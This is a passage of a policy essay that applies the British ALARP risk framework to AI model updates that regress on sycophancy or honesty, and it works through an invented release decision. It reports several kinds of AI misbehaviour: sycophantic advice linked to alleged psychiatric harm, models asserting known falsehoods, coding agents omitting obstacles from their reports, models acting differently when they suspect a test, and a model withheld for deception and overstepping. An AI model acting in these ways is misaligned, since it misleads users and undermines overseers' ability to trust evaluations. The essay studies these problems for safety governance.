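In the more sycophantic version, the slant rose from 29 points to 59. This weakened the convergence but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. An ALARP assessment would compare the update with the old model, and by that comparison the extra sycophancy made the advice less useful as a corrective. A developer could cite the comparison with no chatbot to argue that even a fairly sycophantic model does little damage.

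According to the study's explanation, users who know roughly how much a chatbot flatters them can discount its advice, so sycophancy does harm mainly when it exceeds what they are used to. An unannounced update can cause this harm by making a model more sycophantic, though the harm may shrink as users adjust. A 30-point increase is much larger than most updates would cause, so the experiment provides little evidence about small declines.

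The sacrifice involved in reducing sycophancy depends partly on whether users like it, and the studies disagree about that. When 500 people in Ibrahim and colleagues' research tried three chatbots, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like some flattery but not a lot, or like it more when talking about their own lives.

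If a developer counts lost user satisfaction as a sacrifice when retraining a model, users' enjoyment of flattery becomes a reason to keep it. Excluding satisfaction entirely would be too strict, because feeling understood may be a real benefit. But Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality even though those responses had made their judgment worse, so ratings like these are poor evidence that an update helps people.

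### Harms that users and reporters have alleged

The most serious claims come from individual cases. According to Georgetown Law's summary of a New York Times investigation, ChatGPT reportedly told one man to stop taking sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to take more ketamine. It also reportedly told him he could fly from a 19-story building if he believed hard enough. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot and later died after charging at police with a knife.

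Nobody can tell from such cases what would have happened without the chatbot, or with a less sycophantic version. A developer could search its logs for signs of crisis to count the vulnerable people using the model, but that wouldn't show how many of them the model had made worse.

The experiments were not designed to detect rare and severe harm, so they do not refute these allegations either. Suppose 1,000 people use a sycophantic chatbot in a trial and none comes to serious harm. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Among 500 million users, that rate would mean serious harm to 1.5 million people.

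The ALARP duty concerns risk, so a developer could have to act without proof of past deaths. Under HSE's guidance, assessors rely less on ordinary probability estimates as uncertainty grows. When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, they assume it will happen and concentrate on the consequences. Applied to chatbots, this approach would justify precautions aimed at people in crisis even though nobody can reliably quantify the risk. It would not justify treating every alleged case as established when calculating how much harm an update does.

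### What current system cards show

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. The reports often compare the model with earlier ones, which is necessary for detecting regressions, but the results can be hard to interpret.

Whether an update counts as a regression depends on which model its users had before. Anthropic's automated audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall, but better than Mythos 5, its direct predecessor.

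A combined score can also hide a change. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5 did, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. Someone who relies on the model for medical facts might care much more about the extra wrong answers than about the net score.

An improvement on one measure may come with worse behavior elsewhere. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated less. It added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a developer can overcorrect for flattery.

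Random error can hide a decline that matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes slightly lower results on election integrity than Opus 5 as within the margin of error. That may mean nothing changed, or that the test was too small to show a change. Suppose the old version of a model gives dishonest answers to 5 percent of 1,000 test questions and the new version to 6 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about 2 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish a one-point rise from chance. If the rise is real and 500 million users each ask one such question a week, the new version will give 5 million more dishonest answers in that time.

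The developer would need about 4,000 questions per version to reduce the margin to one point. Running them would cost very little compared with the possible harm, so ALARP would often require the larger test as a precaution.

More questions will not help if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. An apparent improvement between versions could therefore partly reflect the model getting better at recognizing tests. OpenAI similarly cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures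 does not establish reliability across settings.

Even a perfect test would measure the model's behavior rather than harm to people. To estimate B, the value of the harm a precaution would prevent, a developer would need to know how often the behavior occurs in ordinary use, how it changes what people do, and how much damage results. Cheng and colleagues' experiments help with the second step, but only for personal conflicts. For honesty regressions, such as coding agents that omit known obstacles, the evidence in system cards covers the first step at most.

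### Honesty has no accepted money value

HSE has values for preventing a death and a serious injury, but nobody has an accepted figure for preventing a lie. Without one, a developer can't calculate B and could choose a figure that makes the precaution look too expensive.

One reply is to value the consequences of dishonesty instead of honesty itself. If a coding agent hides a failed test, the harm includes the cost of repairing whatever breaks later. This works well for business software, but it treats a lie that does no further damage as harmless, and many people would still object to being lied to.

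Another reply is that money values can reflect more than physical harm. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure because it thought people would pay more to avoid one, and it planned research to check this. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* also supports further study of how these values should vary with context. Researchers could ask people what they would pay for a more honest chatbot, but the answers might not be useful if users can't tell when a chatbot is misleading them.

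A developer can also work backward from the cost of a precaution. Suppose it costs £300,000 and would prevent 10 million misleading answers. With a D of 3, the developer may leave it out only if the harm prevented is worth less than £100,000, or a penny per answer. The developer doesn't need an exact value for honesty to see that a penny is very little for bad medical advice, though perhaps not for overpraising a poem. This is probably the most useful reply because it gives people a question they can argue about sensibly, though it doesn't settle the cases between these two.

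### Mild harm to many and severe harm to a few

A sycophantic update might make millions of people slightly less satisfied with their friends and contribute to a crisis for a few. If a developer adds these harms together, the mild ones can dominate. As in the earlier example of equal weighing, the total then depends on valuing the mild harm to within fractions of a penny per person, which nobody can do.

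Assessing hypothetical people separately, as HSE does, works better than a single total. For a chatbot, one hypothetical person might have a history of psychosis, talk to the model for hours each day, and have nobody else to check ideas with. The developer would consider precautions for that person, such as a patch that changes how the model responds to signs of delusion, and could apply a higher disproportion factor to that person's risk.

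The mild harms would get a much lower factor, perhaps 2 or less, so for them ALARP would come close to weighing risk and sacrifice equally. That seems right, since the people who bear the mild harms are largely the ones who enjoy the improvements. The estimate for the vulnerable person is the weak point, because HSE's limits are yearly chances of death and no published study gives that figure for a sycophantic model.

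### Deception as a wrong

Some people hold that deceiving someone is wrong in itself, not a quantity of risk. Immanuel Kant argued that lying is wrong whatever its consequences. On this view, a developer can't justify deceiving its users by showing that the sacrifice needed for honesty is 2 or even 200 times the benefit.

The objection is right about deliberate choices. If a developer trained a model to conceal its mistakes because users gave higher ratings to confident answers, it would be strange to ask whether honesty required too great a sacrifice. HSE's framework leaves room for prohibiting a practice outright. HSE notes that lawmakers originally restricted young people's work with lead mainly for ethical reasons. It also accepts that society may reject some risks even when experts consider the controls adequate. A developer could likewise prohibit deliberate deception and apply ALARP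 only to the remaining risks.

But most honesty regressions are probably accidents of training. No developer can guarantee that a language model will never mislead anyone, so a ban on any chance of deception would also forbid the old version and every other chatbot. The developer can only make accidental failures rarer, and it needs some way to decide how much effort is enough.

A critic could object, with some justification, that a developer can't call a regression an accident once it has found the problem in testing. A company that knows its model omits obstacles from its reports, and releases it without telling anyone, is itself misleading its customers. Disclosing the regression would largely remove that wrong, although users would still receive the misleading reports. The hardest case is a behavior like the one Anthropic described in Mythos 5.1, which more often followed instructions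 to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Whether that is an accident or a policy depends on how Anthropic trained the model and what it chose to do once it knew about the behavior.

### Whether the previous version sets the standard

If an older model was more honest, its developer has already shown that this level of honesty is achievable. HSE's 2001 framework was meant to improve standards "or at least maintain" them. A developer that justified a less honest model by its other benefits would be making something close to a reverse ALARP argument.

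But the previous version is a whole product rather than a control. Replacing it is more like redesigning the pipeline's protection than removing a guard from a machine, and a redesign may legitimately weaken one safeguard if keeping it would be grossly disproportionate. The old version's honesty may also have come with faults that the new version corrects, such as a habit of refusing to answer.

Treating the best past result as a permanent minimum would also mean that the standard rises partly through luck. Suppose ten versions of a model are equally honest, and each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest of the ten results will be about 1.5 points above the models' true level, and an eleventh version that is just as honest will probably seem to have declined.

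A fairer standard is the version that users would otherwise keep using, which matches HSE's practice of starting from the present situation. For any decline from that version, the developer would need evidence that the sacrifice required to remove it was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Matching the old version would not always be enough. If the old version was highly sycophantic and an easy fix existed, ALARP would require the fix even though there was no regression.

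### Good practice in a young field

No regulator exists to recognize good practice for sycophancy or honesty. Where good practice does not exist, HSE starts from an option "known to be reasonably practicable" and asks whether the duty-holder could do more.

Several measures would qualify as a starting point because developers already use them or have promised to, so a competitor could hardly call them impracticable. A developer can run sycophancy tests before launch, as OpenAI said it would after April 2025, and compare each model with its predecessor, as Anthropic does. It can also keep the old version ready for a rollback and publish known regressions so that users can allow for them. These measures may not be enough, because companies under the same commercial pressure may settle on tests that are too easy.

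These measures also address how to find a regression but don't establish how large a regression a developer may accept. A developer could run every test, publish an honest account of a serious decline and release the model anyway. Whether it should have done more would still depend on how much sacrifice the remaining precautions required and how much harm they would have prevented.

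## A release decision worked through under each rule

Suppose a developer has an update ready for a chatbot with 100 million weekly users. The update is better than the current version at most tasks but more sycophantic. The developer can release it now or hold it for four weeks while retraining removes the extra sycophancy. The case and all its figures are invented, because no study has measured how often a sycophantic update causes serious harm.

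Holding the update for four weeks would cost £22 million. Users would go without improvements worth 4p a week to each of them, which comes to £16 million in total. The developer would lose the other £6 million, because the old version needs more computing power and costs £1.5 million a week more to run.

Releasing the update would cause one extra severe harm, such as a psychiatric emergency, for every 10 million user-weeks. (A user-week is one person using the chatbot for one week.) Four weeks of use by 100 million people make 400 million user-weeks, so the release would cause 40 severe harms before the corrected version replaced it. If each counts as a tenth of a death, and preventing a death is worth an illustrative £2.5 million, the harm comes to

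40 × 0.1 × £2.5 million = £10 million

The cost of holding the update is 2.2 times the harm that holding it would prevent (22 / 10), so under equal weighing the developer releases it. With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer has to hold the update because the ratio is below 3. With a factor of 2, the developer may release it. Under an absolute bar on increased sycophancy, the developer has to hold the update whatever the figures are.

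ALARP can therefore give either answer, depending on whether the disproportion factor is 2 or 3, a choice no court has made. Small changes to the inputs matter just as much. If the improvements were worth 3.5p a week to each user instead of 4p, holding the update would cost £20 million, and the developer would have to hold it even at a factor of 2. If they were worth slightly more than 6p, the developer could release it even at a factor of 3. Equal weighing had the same weakness in the earlier half-cent example, and a higher factor only moves the point at which fractions of a penny decide the outcome.

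The result depends even more on which costs the developer may count. ONR does not let a nuclear site include sacrifices outside its own undertaking, such as costs borne by a neighboring site. If the developer had to exclude its users' £16 million for the same reason, the ratio would be 0.6, and even a factor of 1 would require holding the update. Including the users' loss seems right, but the decision then relies on the figure the developer can most easily inflate.

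Treating a severe harm as a tenth of a death is also a guess. If each of the 40 harms were valued at £45,600, HSE's figure for an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week, they would total £1.8 million and the ratio would be about 12. If each counted as half a death, they would total £50 million and the ratio would be 0.44.

### If the harm rate is wrong

HSE treats a tenfold error in an accident frequency as ordinary, and an estimate for a chatbot could easily be further off. If the true harm rate is a tenth of the estimate, the release causes 4 severe harms and the ratio is 22. If it is ten times the estimate, the release causes 400 and the ratio is 0.22.

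| Rule | Rate ten times lower (ratio 22) | Original estimate (ratio 2.2) | Rate ten times higher (ratio 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighing | Release | Release | Hold |
| Factor of 2 | Release | Release | Hold |
| Factor of 3 | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Factor of 10 | Release | Hold | Hold |
| Absolute bar | Hold | Hold | Hold |

At the lower rate, only the absolute bar holds back the update, and users give up £22 million to avoid £1 million of harm. At the higher rate, every rule holds it back. A factor of 3 and equal weighing lead to different decisions only if the true number of severe harms is between 30 and 88, a narrow part of the range from 4 to 400. Over most of that range, a better estimate of the harm would help settle the decision more than a better choice of factor.

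The developer could also average over the three rates. If they are equally likely, the expected number of severe harms is (4 + 40 + 400) / 3, or 148, valued at £37 million. The ratio is then about 0.6, so the developer would hold the update even under equal weighing. As with the pipeline, this works only if the original figure was a central estimate.

In a circular it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to invoke the precautionary principle if there was a plausible reason to expect serious harm and the evidence was too uncertain for cost-benefit analysis to rule out a precaution confidently. A developer whose ratio could be anywhere from 0.22 to 22 can't confidently rule out holding the release, so this rule leads to a similar answer. But the circular also required the risk to be societal, and HSE wrote it with explosions and toxic releases in mind, so it fits poorly with harms that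 happen one at a time.

### A patch and the choice of baseline

Now suppose the developer has a cheaper option, a £0.5 million change to the system prompt that would reduce severe harms from 40 to 20. The change would prevent £5 million of harm at a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.1, so both ALARP and equal weighing require it if the developer releases the update.

Whether the developer must still hold the update depends on the baseline. Holding it prevents £10 million of harm compared with releasing it unpatched, so the ratio is still 2.2. Compared with releasing it patched, holding prevents only the remaining £5 million, and the ratio is 4.4. With a factor of 3, the developer must hold the update on the first comparison but may release it on the second.

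HSE's documents can support either answer. In the circular, HSE told inspectors to judge every option, and every combination of options, against the same baseline, which favors holding the release. But according to HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases and the use of good practice* (2003), the starting point for a new installation should be current good practice, followed by a check on whether anything further is reasonably practicable. If a prompt patch counts as good practice, the developer starts from the patched version and may release it.

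The second comparison makes more sense if the patch works. Once it is in place, £22 million buys only £5 million worth of safety, and the pipeline operator used the same reasoning to leave out patrols after laying slabs. But this comparison gives the developer a reason to exaggerate what the patch does. If the patch removes only 20 percent of the harm, £8 million remains, the ratio is 2.75, and a factor of 3 still holds back the update. The patch has to remove at least about 27 percent of the harm to change the decision. Under the British burden of proof, the developer would have to show that reduction for the people likely to come to harm, and a lower score on a general test of flattery might not be enough.

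ONR's guide to ALARP limits this temptation by saying that duty-holders should start with the safest option and justify any move away from it. It also allows a quick, simple measure to come before a fuller one, which resembles releasing the patched update and correcting it four weeks later. But a nuclear site that does this usually has the hazard already, while the developer would be creating one by releasing the update.

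### Who bears the risk

The factor should also depend on how much risk each person faces. HSE's limits are yearly, so suppose the original harm rate persists for a year. The update would then cause 520 severe harms, equivalent to 52 deaths.

Spread evenly over 100 million users, that is a risk of death of about 1 in 1.9 million per person a year, in the broadly acceptable region. HSE's old scale set the factor there at 1 or possibly 2, so with a ratio of 2.2 the developer could release the update.

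If the same total harm falls entirely on 100,000 vulnerable users, each faces a risk of about 1 in 1,900 a year. That is five times the limit for members of the public, so the risk is intolerable. The patch would lower it to about 1 in 3,800, which is still intolerable. The developer would have to withhold the update even with the patch, because the ratio would be 4.4 and the scale sets a factor of at least 10 at the limit itself.

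Real harm probably falls somewhere between these extremes. In a letter to 13 AI companies, US state Attorneys General (2025) wrote that sycophantic and delusional outputs had harmed both vulnerable people and people with no prior vulnerability. But even if only a fifth of the harm fell on the 100,000, their risk would be about 1 in 9,600, still just above the limit.

HSE's limits concern deaths, so these comparisons hold only if about one severe harm in ten is fatal. They also depend on the size of the group. If 520,000 people shared all the harm, their risk would be exactly 1 in 10,000, and higher if fewer did. A critic could therefore make almost any risk look intolerable by choosing a small enough group after the fact. To prevent this, the developer should define who counts as vulnerable before estimating how many such users there are.

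A developer might object that the faulty version would be in use for only four weeks. Over that time the risk to each of the 100,000 is 1 in 25,000, which would be tolerable if it were the whole year's risk. ONR's consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) addresses this argument under "Time at risk". ONR accepts that a period of heightened risk can be justified, but not by its short duration alone, and the case should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer period. Its examples include fixing an urgent fault and dismantling an old plant, where accepting some extra risk now makes people safer later. Releasing a more capable chatbot four weeks early is hard to fit into that category.

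Because the harm is concentrated, the developer could also target a precaution at the 100,000 users. If it could recognize them, it could leave them on the old version, and the improvements they missed would be worth only £16,000. Suppose a system to recognize them costs £1 million to build and finds people who account for half the harm. It would prevent £5 million of harm, a ratio of cost to harm prevented of about 0.2, so the developer should build it under any rule that counts costs. However, such a system may be impossible to build, and some users would object to a company inferring their mental health from their conversations.

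### Applying the presumption against relaxation

If the developer treats the old version's behavior as an existing control, it doesn't need any of these figures. HSE's circular has two exceptions, a less toxic substance and fewer people at risk. Neither has a counterpart here, so the developer holds back the update.

On the day of the decision, the presumption has the same effect as an absolute bar. Good evidence that this degree of sycophancy does a tenth of the expected harm could overcome the presumption but not an absolute bar. Such evidence would be like finding that a substance is less toxic than previously thought. Showing that users would gain £16 million would not overcome either one.

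The presumption is attractive because it removes the developer's least reliable estimates from the decision. But it depends on treating a whole earlier model like a guard on a machine, and it sets no limit on cost. If the retraining failed and the hold lasted a year, users and the developer would lose £286 million. Under ALARP, the developer would at least have to reconsider, although in this example the ratio would still be 2.2 because the harm avoided grows at the same rate as the cost.

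### What a quick rollback changes

Developers can withdraw a model much faster than carmakers can recall cars. In April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling back its GPT-4o update about five days after the rollout began. At the original harm rate, five days of use by 100 million people would cause about seven severe harms instead of 40.

A rollback ends the update's benefits as well as its harm, so the option to roll back does not always favour releasing. Suppose the developer is certain to withdraw the update after one week, and the rollback costs £1 million. Holding the update would now prevent £2.5 million of harm. It would forfeit one week's benefits and savings, worth £5.5 million, but avoid the £1 million rollback, for a net cost of £4.5 million. The ratio of cost to harm prevented is 4.5 / 2.5, or 1.8. This is below 2, so a factor of 2 rules out the one-week release, although it allowed the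 four-week one.

Rollback helps when the developer doesn't know the harm rate before release but can learn it afterward. With the same three equally likely rates, withdrawing the update after a week only if the rate proves to be the highest reduces the expected harm from £37 million to £12 million. The expected cost of holding also falls, to about £16 million, because in the worst case users would have had the improvements for only a week. The ratio of cost to harm rises from 0.6 to about 1.3, so the developer would now release the update under equal weighing but still hold it under a factor of 2 or 3.

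That calculation assumes a week is long enough to measure the harm, which is doubtful. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million users would have a psychiatric emergency in an ordinary week for unrelated reasons. That number would vary by chance by about 30 in either direction. Ten extra cases would be undetectable, and 100 would stand out only if somebody counted every case, which no developer can do. A trial on 1 percent of users would limit the damage but reveal even less, since even at the highest rate it would produce only one extra severe harm a week.

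OpenAI could act quickly in 2025 because users noticed the problem in the model's behavior within days. In the invented case, the developer already knows that the model is more sycophantic, so watching its behavior after launch would confirm this but not show how many people it harms. Rollback is therefore more useful against regressions that testing missed than against one the developer has decided to accept.

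A rollback also can't undo harm. Someone who stopped taking medication on a chatbot's advice may not start again when the model changes. The Attorneys General asked companies to directly notify users exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic outputs. Such notices would address part of this problem at little cost.

Finally, releasing the update may take away the pressure to fix it. If the corrected version arrives after 12 weeks instead of four, the release causes 120 severe harms worth £30 million, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Even under equal weighing, the developer would then have held the update. ONR's draft warns inspectors about operators that repeatedly extend a period of heightened risk because they haven't finished the necessary work. A developer that relies on a short exposure to justify a release should commit to a date for withdrawing the update if the correction isn't ready.

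### Who chooses the factor and checks the sums

At a British chemical site, the company does the first calculation and the regulator reviews it. HSE's circular required the assessment or inspection team to judge gross disproportion collectively. No regulator does this for AI releases, so a developer that calculates a ratio of 2.2 can then decide whether the factor is 2 or 3.

Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set the acceptable level of risk through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. Without such a rule, AI developers set their risk tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose, and most outsiders can't tell what it is. Campos and colleagues recommend that, until regulators act, developers state their tolerance, consult the public,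 and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

For the same reason, a developer should publish its disproportion factor, and how it values severe harms and users' benefits, before it knows the ratio for any particular update. This would stop it from choosing a factor of 2 because the ratio came out at 2.2, though the factor could still be wrong.

Self-assessment has produced both kinds of decision at OpenAI. When the company launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Outsiders therefore had little chance to question the decision beforehand. OpenAI has since promised to explain known limitations even for incremental updates.

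In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the deception and overstepping described earlier. In doing so it gave up an improvement, since the model was less prone to laziness, according to the Wall Street Journal's account as relayed in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch over an honesty regression. But OpenAI also had a reputation for caution to protect, since its chief executive had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders can't tell whether the company applied something like a high factor or something closer to a bar.

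An internal veto would give the decision to someone who doesn't gain from the launch. Campos and colleagues propose a named owner for each risk, oversight by the board, and an audit function protected from peer pressure. The Attorneys General asked for similar changes, including separating decisions about model safety from revenue and naming the executives responsible for sycophantic outputs. OpenAI's promise to let behavior problems block a launch moves toward such a veto, though a company can override or rewrite its own promise.

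A veto can also make a company too cautious. A veto-holder who takes the blame for harm but not for lost benefits will tend to hold back every doubtful update, much as nuclear companies add filters that nobody requires. Publishing the factor would help here too, because the veto-holder would know when releasing is acceptable.

Outside review is the best protection against a developer that inflates its costs or understates the harm. The Attorneys General asked companies to accept independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and to let academics and civil society groups evaluate systems before release and publish the results without company approval. Companies had until January 16, 2026 to confirm they would comply. The letter is a demand, not a regulation, and it calls for "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests but does not define how much sycophancy is too much.

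The time a review takes also counts as a sacrifice. In the invented case, a two-week review that delayed the launch would cost £11 million, slightly more than the harm from four weeks of the faulty version. Reviewing every small update would be hard to justify. In its draft, ONR asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, and a similar approach could work for AI. Outsiders would check the factor, the harm estimates and the method in advance, and audit a sample of decisions afterward. They would review an individual update before launch only if the developer's own tests found a substantial regression or the risk to vulnerable users might be intolerable. Other updates would be subject to an internal veto.

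Courts may also review some of these decisions. The Attorneys General warned that allowing widespread sycophantic outputs may already violate state laws on defective products, warnings and deceptive practices. Those laws don't use the British test, so a factor of 3 would not be a defense in itself. But a developer that had recorded its options, estimates and reasons before the launch could show the court that record, which the National Coal Board did not have in *Edwards*.
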